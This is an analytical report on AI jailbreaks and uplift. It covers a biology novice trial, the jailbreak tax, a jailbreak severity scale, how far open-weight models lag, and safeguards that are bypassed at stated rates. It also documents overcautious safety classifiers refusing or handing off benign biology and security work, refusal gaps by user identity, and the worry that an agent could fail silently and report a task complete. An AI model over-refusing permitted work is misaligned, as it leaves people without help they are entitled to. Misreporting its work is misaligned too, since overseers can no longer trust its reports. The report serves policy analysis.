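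For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or human help.

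The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial is the closest thing to an experiment on what a novice would gain from a jailbreak that took no effort and did not reduce the model's abilities. The models may still have refused some requests, though, because of their training.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and at almost every step more of its members got at least that far. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, the AI group's success on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

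The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants also had trouble making full use of the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used AI more weren't more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading about it.

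### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation for some of the failures. The researchers and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task.

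Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of them had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore about 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted as having started correctly. The participants who chose well may also have been more capable, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice.

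The models caused some of these mistakes. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions. Newer models should therefore help novices more than the trial suggests, particularly those who write poor questions.

### Who gains as the tax falls

When a jailbreak removes less of a model's ability, the gap narrows between jailbreakers and vetted users with the same skills and equipment. A criminal group with its own security specialists could then get almost as much from a jailbroken model as a bank's security team gets from Mythos. A beginner using the same jailbreak could still get far less than that group. But beginners should also benefit from a less damaging jailbreak, because they are the least able to spot the errors that a more damaging one introduces.

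People with some training may gain the most, rather than complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that users with basic university-level biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI. But they could check this only for growing cells, and they excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so the trial couldn't compare novices with people who had substantial training.

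Some skills are also much easier to acquire than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) says that a person can learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks without supervision. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. A jailbroken model doesn't directly give its user either kind of experience, but needing weeks of practice won't stop a patient person. Equipment may be a greater obstacle, because someone working alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials that participants in the trial already had.

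### Whether autonomous models make skill matter less

If a model can do the work itself, its user needs less skill. This has gone furthest in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's simulated network without human help, so a novice with the same access and supporting software might have done the same. But specialists had set up the test, and a real attacker would also have to choose a target and avoid getting caught.

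AI ability in biology is changing more slowly. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that AI agents matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented technical steps. They had mixed results on tasks that called for creativity, and they couldn't carry out the whole process. In October, AISI researchers tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialist biology software from limited descriptions. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had substantial success with some tools but little with a highly complex one, and that some of the success may have come from memory. Withholding such software offers less protection where agents can rebuild it.

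Laboratories are becoming more automated too. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared the materials and handled some of the breakdowns. The person requesting an experiment might not need those skills, but would need access to a laboratory where other people had them.

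Experts will also benefit from more autonomous models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents let a wider range of people do some biological design work and let experts test far more designs. A beginner could therefore become much more capable without catching up with experts.

Autonomy may also bring back some of the jailbreak tax. Less skilled jailbreakers must leave more of the work to the model, and Zhu and colleagues measured the largest losses of ability on long independent tasks. Vetted users can run the same tasks without that loss. If attackers learn to jailbreak agents with as little loss as they already can when a model answers single questions, beginners would gain the most.

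## What a jailbreak adds when other models are freely available

Even a jailbreak that leaves a model's ability intact gives its user nothing new if a freely available model can do the same work. A jailbreak's effect on access therefore depends on uplift, which is what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do with other available tools.

In the example of 1,000 actors, the only alternative to full access was the public version, with 40 points of capability against 100. Suppose that an open-weight model with 80 points now comes out. Then, in points,

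uplift = 100 × (1 − jailbreak tax) − 80, or zero if that is negative.

A jailbreak without a tax used to add 60 points and now adds 20. With the average tax of 7.7% that Zhu and colleagues measured on Opus 4.6, it adds about 12. With a tax of 25%, the jailbroken model scores 75 points and the open model scores 80, so the user would do better with the open model.

The best alternative could also be an ordinary security tool, or a hosted model with weak safeguards such as Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI could jailbreak for $58. When a better alternative appears, the baseline rises, so a jailbreak can lose its value even if no developer fixes it.

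### Anthropic's severity scale

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after its withdrawal in June, it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that helps only novices.
- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks on which the same jailbreak works.
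- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero.

The four scores together give a level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the score for capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

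Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that a huge number of programs use. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been serious. A jailbreak that produces the same output today scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The principle is reasonable, but someone has to decide which other tools count and whether they are as good. Anthropic has an interest in that decision. It had just temporarily lost its best public model over a reported jailbreak, and had defended itself partly by comparing the disputed output with what weaker models could do. On this scale, a successful comparison reduces the score to zero. A rater may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which limits a developer's discretion but doesn't help if the rater has already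 set capability gain too low.

Anthropic drafted the scale with its Glasswing partners and took advice from government. It calls the scale an early draft and asks for criticism. One possible criticism of how the scale treats discoverability is that a jailbreak known only to one skilled group scores lower than an equally powerful public one, even though that group may be a state able to do far more damage than the average user of a public jailbreak. Scores also need dates, because the level of an old jailbreak should fall as other tools improve but rise again if the jailbreak still works on a stronger model.

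The same baseline affects what honest users can do without a jailbreak. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can find, and to block only searches for flaws those models can't find. If the company keeps to that rule, better open models should lead it to unblock more of Fable.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measure. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

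These lags keep changing. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. The lag will shrink again when somebody releases a better open model.

Several other groups have measured the lag, some in particular domains. The research organisation Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Two of its researchers, Lee and Barry (2026), examined hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and AISI did the same in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared a Chinese open model with earlier closed ones in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate the lag on long tasks.

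| What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka, December |
| General ability | Average of the leaders since January | 4 | Epoch AI, May |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI, July |
| Long tasks | Estimate from several models | 4.4 | Mozilla, September |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Leading open models | About 7 | Epoch AI, September |
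| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 | CAISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI, July |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Lee and Barry, October |

All of these lags fall between three and seven months. It's less clear whether open models are further behind in cyber than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. AISI gives a range because GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going for a long time. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models have caught up somewhat.

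The gap varies much more between tasks than the table suggests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition maths problems and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. Their scores were 21.4% and 57.2% on building attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 41.7% and 80.1% on rewriting software in another programming language. A jailbreak of Mythos Preview would therefore have added a great deal for someone attacking browsers, but practically nothing for someone who wanted help with maths.

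The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not. Mozilla notes that one popular index scores Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as the public gets them, including the handovers to weaker models. That score therefore leaves out the ability that a jailbreak would unlock. AISI and CAISI avoided most of this problem in their cyber tests by turning off the closed models' outer filters. Raschka points out that developers may have had equally good private models earlier, which matters for their staff and for partners with early access.

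Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, reports that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla's report also says that the gap "resets every release cycle", which fits the record of the past two years better than a steady decline to zero.

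An open-weight model may also complete the same task as a closed model but do so much less reliably. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had first completed in April. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of 10 attempts, against six or seven for the best closed models. In a separate test with 41 browser flaws, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

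Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 could solve some tasks that no publicly evaluated model had solved at the end of 2025, but the best closed models were clearly better at keeping a long operation going. One success in 10 may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts, but an attacker who has to avoid detection would probably value reliability more.

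None of these measures gives a lag for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

### Who can use an open model's full ability

Open-weight models have safeguards too, but people who run a model themselves can remove them. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* examines how much dangerous capability becomes available when they do. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters on hazardous chemistry. They multiplied each model's accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it complied with, and called the result its effective dangerous capability. For example, a model with 80% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests would score 8%. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 95%, it would score 76%.

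In tests of Llama 3 models with their safeguards removed, effective dangerous capability grew substantially with model size, because larger models had more relevant knowledge and also complied with requests. The baseline for judging what a jailbreak adds therefore depends on how capable open models are, and their refusals make little lasting difference. However, the study used a small set of multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge, which is much less than the ability to make a weapon, and Llama 3 is now an old family of models.

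The newest open models often don't need such modification. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the attack-building tasks it received as an agent. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the models' developer, Z.ai, but CAISI's results for the earlier model make their finding believable.

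Larger models also cost more to run, so the best freely available model a person can use depends on their budget. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less before. Someone with a gaming computer may therefore have an alternative that is up to a year behind the best closed models, while someone who rents servers has one that is three to seven months behind. The same jailbreak adds more for the person with the gaming computer, if they can afford it.

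Renting an open model can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An attacker who needs only the abilities that closed models had last winter has no reason to pay for a jailbreak.

### Catching up with a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of improvements in chips and training methods. The access effect is that training a model of a given quality costs less, so more developers can do it. The performance effect is that every developer can train a better model for the same money, so the developers with the most money continue to reach new capabilities first.

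Suppose a model's score rises by 20 points whenever its developer spends ten times as much on training. A small developer with $10 million gets 60 points, and a large one with $1 billion gets 100. If training then becomes ten times as efficient, the small developer gets 80 points, which would previously have cost $100 million, and the large developer gets 120, which nobody had before. The gap between them is still 40 points.

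The gap does narrow if there is a ceiling. If nothing useful lies beyond 105 points, the large developer gains only five points from the improvement and its lead shrinks to 25. GLM-5.2's maths scores look like an example, since neither model had much room left to improve. No one has reached a ceiling in hacking real networks. Pilz and colleagues also note that large developers have been increasing their spending faster than others, which widens the gap, while a developer that publishes its weights lets everyone skip the cost of training, which narrows it.

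Epoch AI's general index shows both effects. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152, but OpenAI had meanwhile reached 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro. These scores have margins of error of several points, but according to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

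The access effect steadily reduces the value of a jailbreak that works only on an old model. But because of the performance effect, any jailbreak that works on the newest model can unlock new capabilities. Jailbreaks can therefore keep some value even if, every year, open models soon match that year's frontier.

### Whether a few months matter

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. On that view, an early jailbreak could be harmful because it gives attackers the capability before defenders are ready. These figures could also be taken to mean that jailbreaks hardly matter, because attackers will soon have the same capability anyway. The better interpretation depends on how long the lag lasts and how quickly defenders use it.

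A simple model shows how. Suppose a new AI model can find a fixed set of flaws in the world's software. Defenders start using it at once and fix flaws at a steady pace until none are left after D months. If attackers get the same ability after s months, their opportunity is the share of flaws still open, added up over the remaining time:

opportunity = (D − s)² ÷ 2D, or zero if s is greater than D.

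One unit means every flaw stays open to attack for one month. Suppose open models catch up after six months, and a jailbreak would give attackers the ability after one month.

| Time defenders need to fix everything | Opportunity without the jailbreak | Opportunity with it | Added by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 12 months | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 years | 24.3 | 29.0 | 4.7 |

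If defenders need five years, the jailbreak increases the attackers' already large opportunity by about 19%. People who think jailbreaks hardly matter probably have this case in mind, though it is also the row where the jailbreak adds the most in absolute terms. If defenders need a year, the jailbreak more than triples the attackers' opportunity. Jailbreaks are less worrying if the lead is shorter. With a lead of three months rather than six, the jailbreak would add 1.7 in the middle row instead of 3.5.

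The table also assumes that as many attackers can use the jailbreak as can later use the open model. If only a tenth as many can, the jailbreak adds a tenth as much, or about 0.35 in the middle row. An expensive jailbreak that few people can use therefore damages the defenders' lead much less than a cheap one, unless those few are unusually dangerous.

Defenders used their lead this year. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing's partners found their 10,000 or more flaws before comparable models reached attackers. One such model, GLM-5.3, arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, by their dating. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai added two weeks by delaying the release of the weights while it strengthened its controls. But the 10,000 is the number of flaws found, and each flaw remains dangerous until somebody writes a fix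 and users install it.

That last step can go badly wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In a case like this, publishing a fix before shipping it helps the attacker, and a lead of several months is useful only if the update goes out quickly.

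Some defenders can also act faster than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face has engineers who can switch models during an incident, while a small hospital may wait months for a supplier to update its equipment. The lead helps the hospital mainly if the supplier has used it.

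Most defenders don't have vetted access, so they can't use the newest capabilities until an open model offers them, which is when attackers get them too. Even Fasano and colleagues, who object to GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that the model can help people secure their systems. Defenders' reliance on open models weakens the case for protecting closed models' lead no matter what, although a jailbreak wouldn't help these defenders much, since few would risk using one at work.

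The argument that a jailbreak or an open-weight release adds little because attackers have alternatives can also become circular. The World Economic Forum article by an employee of Reflection proposes judging open-weight releases by the new capability they create, and argues that sophisticated attackers already have capable AI. If people excuse jailbreaks because open models exist, and excuse open models because attackers already have other AI, neither argument justifies the first route that gives attackers a capability, because that route provides all the uplift. Later routes only make access wider or cheaper.

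Predictions about open models also depend on developers continuing to publish their best ones. Z.ai's delay was only two weeks, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights and decided against it. A longer delay or a ban would extend closed models' lead over open ones and make a jailbreak more valuable.

Biology may be closest to the bottom row of the table. Pilz and colleagues warn that the technology may favour attackers so heavily that having better models would not be enough for defence. Developing and distributing a vaccine also takes far longer than updating a browser. A lead of a few months would then do little for defenders by itself, but an early jailbreak could still do a lot of harm, because people would remain exposed throughout the extra time it gave attackers.

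## On whom safety filters fall in everyday use

Most defenders use the public versions of hosted models, as do students, biologists and everyone else without vetted access. Developers design the filters on those versions to stop a small number of attackers. But a filter acts on requests, and many harmless requests resemble dangerous ones.

### Four bands of cyber request

Honest people work in all four of the bands into which Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5.

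| Band | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, turning a flaw into a working attack, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block everything, for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
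| Benign | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it, coursework | Allow everything, apart from errors |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques in the top band for legitimate work, but it blocks these techniques anyway because of the harm they can do. In lower bands, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through because of the safety margin.

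A filter can have a low false-positive rate and still block a whole profession. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that a classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, blocking a system administrator's request for help with a firewall is a false positive, but blocking a request from a penetration tester with a signed contract is not, because Anthropic meant to block it.

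In September, Anthropic began letting any user ask Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model is still not allowed to look for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for the new model because of its greater hacking ability.

### What the last few harmful requests cost

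Suppose people send a model a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The developer can choose between two invented filters.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless blocks for each harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: catches 95%, with 2% false alarms | 950 | 19,980 | 21 |
| Broad: catches 99%, with 10% false alarms | 990 | 99,900 | 101 |

Even with the narrow filter, more than 95% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. The broad filter blocks another 40 harmful requests and another 79,920 harmless ones, or about 2,000 harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

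Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 40 requests would have led to. If a false alarm costs the average user $1 in lost time, stopping each extra harmful request costs about $2,000. That is very little to pay to withhold a missing step in making a biological weapon, but it is wasted if the attacker could have got the same answer from a free model.

The trade-off also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the broad filter would catch four more of them than the narrow one, and it would block about 20,000 more harmless requests for each of those four.

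An average rate can also hide how unevenly false alarms fall on users. Suppose that 200,000 of the million requests, including all the harmful ones, come from people working in security or biology, and that every false alarm falls on this group. The broad filter, with its 10% average, would then block about half of the group's harmless requests and none of anyone else's. The narrow filter would block about a tenth of the group's harmless requests.

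### Measured false alarms

The best outside measurements of Fable 5 come from its first days on the market, and they show this kind of concentration. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test on seconds0.pages.dev, gave the model 120 questions from a standard set of multiple-choice exams. The classifiers blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
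|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The sample was small, and the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject's set instead of choosing at random. Still, if those questions were typical, the filter would be very unlikely to block all 15 biology questions unless it was blocking at least four-fifths of school biology questions overall.

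The zero for computer security doesn't mean that security workers had little trouble, because the exam questions cover concepts, while professionals ask a model to carry out tasks. Vals AI, a company that tests models, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

The same article gives rates from other evaluators. Fable handed about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, a mix of 10 tests of useful work, and about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents. Anthropic's early figure was less than 5% of sessions. These numbers are compatible because evaluators ask far more science questions than the average customer does.

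An overall average can hide how much refusals affect a particular subject. When Vals AI counted Fable's refusals as failures, instead of letting Opus answer, Fable's score on Vals AI's general index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

All these measurements predate the changes of August and September. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6 and reports that this cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in its testing. The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

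In cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on real sessions from two older Opus models, using only sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than the less capable Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In a related test, though, Sonnet 5 let through some searches for flaws in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says customers should still expect frequent switches to another model on routine security tasks with every Fable model, including 5.2.

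### Who runs into the filters

Security workers complained within a day of Fable 5's release. InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, cites Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team, who says the model refused anything even indirectly connected with security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo found that just asking for secure code got him moved to the weaker model. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so moving him was an error by the company's own standard.

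The problem predates Fable. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the defenders' requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. Across the three models, the refusal rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 18.9% for responding to an attack. Anthropic now puts both tasks in the benign band, which suggests that it at least intends to refuse defenders less often.

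Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. Some of those checks monitor the model itself for misbehaviour, so users may have to wait even when nobody suspects them of anything.

**Biologists** have reported some of the strangest cases. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, said Fable 5 switched to the weaker model at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* covered his complaint and similar ones from other users. Anthropic's checks also cover stored memory, files, search results and connected services, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block, which might explain some of these cases.

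A filter that changes from day to day is harder for researchers to plan around than one that always blocks virology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, bede.im, 2026) describes a week in which Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in sequence analysis but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

Biologists may also have to pay for requests that are refused. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model produces any output. It doesn't charge for equivalent blocks in cybersecurity because, it says, false positives are more common there. But Anthropic intends to block much professional biology, so a toxicologist with a legitimate question could be charged for a block that Anthropic wouldn't count as a false positive.

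**AI researchers** face a narrower restriction. Fable hands over requests about a few tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one across many machines.

The effect of a false alarm also depends on the user's setup. In Anthropic's apps, Opus automatically answers blocked requests. Programmers who connect to the model directly must set up that handover themselves, and until they do, a blocked request fails. The anonymous tester warned that one such failure can halt a larger job involving several agents. A person can notice a refusal and ask again, but Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent defending a network might fail silently and report the task as complete.

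People without an institution have fewer ways to recover from any of this. A company can assign an engineer to configure the handover, pay for a second supplier and apply for vetted access, though that process has faults. A freelancer or student is more likely to have one subscription and no one to ask. Individuals may also be worse off if a developer misjudges them. Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged, so if false alarms about defensive work contribute to a flag, a harmless researcher could face more of them.

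### Whether a user's identity changes the answer

The filters described so far respond mainly to the subject of a request. Some models also treat the same request differently depending on who seems to be asking.

In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that it refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the biography described a younger, female or Asian-American user. The same year, Poole-Dayan and colleagues put short biographies before factual multiple-choice questions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that, in this second study, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States, and withheld information from them more often.

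Haq and Saldías tested two newer open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, on about 2,200 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Each prompt gave the model the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence to complete. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive.

Qwen never refused. Gemma refused the user who said he was Black 7.5 percentage points more often than the one who said he was White, after adjustment for differences between prompts. It refused the Singaporean user 1.8 points less often than the White one, so this test didn't reproduce the earlier penalty for foreigners.

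Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety filters that react to racial labels, but their data are less clear. Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit policy refusals, and the White user received the most, 15. Nearly all the others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which could easily come from a small model's confusion over an unfinished sentence. The evasions still meant worse service for the Black user, who received 630 of them, but they are weak evidence about safeguards.

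The user's dialect mattered much less than their stated identity. When the instruction contained no biography, Gemma gave 95 evasive answers to standard English and 116 to African American English, both far below 630.

Education produced a much larger gap in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), in which models answered a survey about abortion stigma in the role of particular people. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in the study that refused any persona, refused 61.2% of those who hadn't finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education. It also refused 60% of those aged 15 to 18, many of whom would still be at school, so the education gap may partly reflect age. A model might reasonably be more careful about portraying a minor on this subject.

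A person can also trigger a refusal just by mentioning their identity. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, cites Llama 3 8B refusing to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." But after adjusting for the toxicity of prompts about each group, the audit found only small gaps in refusal rates between groups, at most 1.16% for Llama 3 8B and 2.16% for Teuken, another model.

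*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests about Jews and Muslims most often. Harmful requests about Americans, Canadians and French people were among those refused least often. These differences affect which groups the models protect from abuse, but they don't show that Muslim users get less help.

Unequal refusals therefore persist in some small open-weight models, while other models in the same experiments show none. This is weak evidence about Fable or Astra, which are far more capable and have separate classifiers. The newer experiments also used English, so they don't show whether people who write in Amharic are refused more often than those who write in English. The documented differences between subjects on the strongest models are much larger than any difference measured between identities on Gemma. At launch,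 Fable blocked every question in the school biology sample and none in mathematics.

### What people do after a refusal

There seem to be no figures for how many wrongly refused users give up, switch models or try a jailbreak. In Anthropic's apps, the easiest response is to do nothing, because the conversation continues on Opus until the user switches back. If they do switch back, the original message may trigger the filter again, so some people probably spend much of their time on the weaker model.

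Users can also reword the request, as Anthropic suggests. This makes it harder to tell an honest user from a jailbreaker. Someone who edits a harmless question until it gets through has reached into the safety margin, as does Anthropic's mildest grade of jailbreak. Counts of minor jailbreaks may therefore include people who only wanted help with their work.

Others go to a competitor, as Hugging Face did during its security incident. To compare what a biologist would get from different models, Constantinides and Quick asked Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and four open-weight models the same question about a soap-like substance that laboratories use to remove human DNA from patients' samples. Only Opus 5.5 refused. The best answers came from Kimi K3 and from DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose answer cost five cents. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored both at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

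That was one question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. But it shows why few honest users would bother with a serious jailbreak. An open model may do the work for a few cents, whereas FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For work that no open model can do, many of these users would have an employer who could apply for vetted access instead.

### The developers' reply

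Developers acknowledge that their filters block harmless work. Anthropic conceded in its June launch post for Fable 5 that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some benign requests at first. OpenAI expected more friction at GPT-6 Astra's launch than it ultimately wants.

Developers defend broad filters as a way to release the rest of a strong model to everyone. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all users, the great majority of whom never ask about biology.

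Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger with no stake in the product, makes the same case more bluntly in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that the public was never going to get Mythos, so the realistic alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time.

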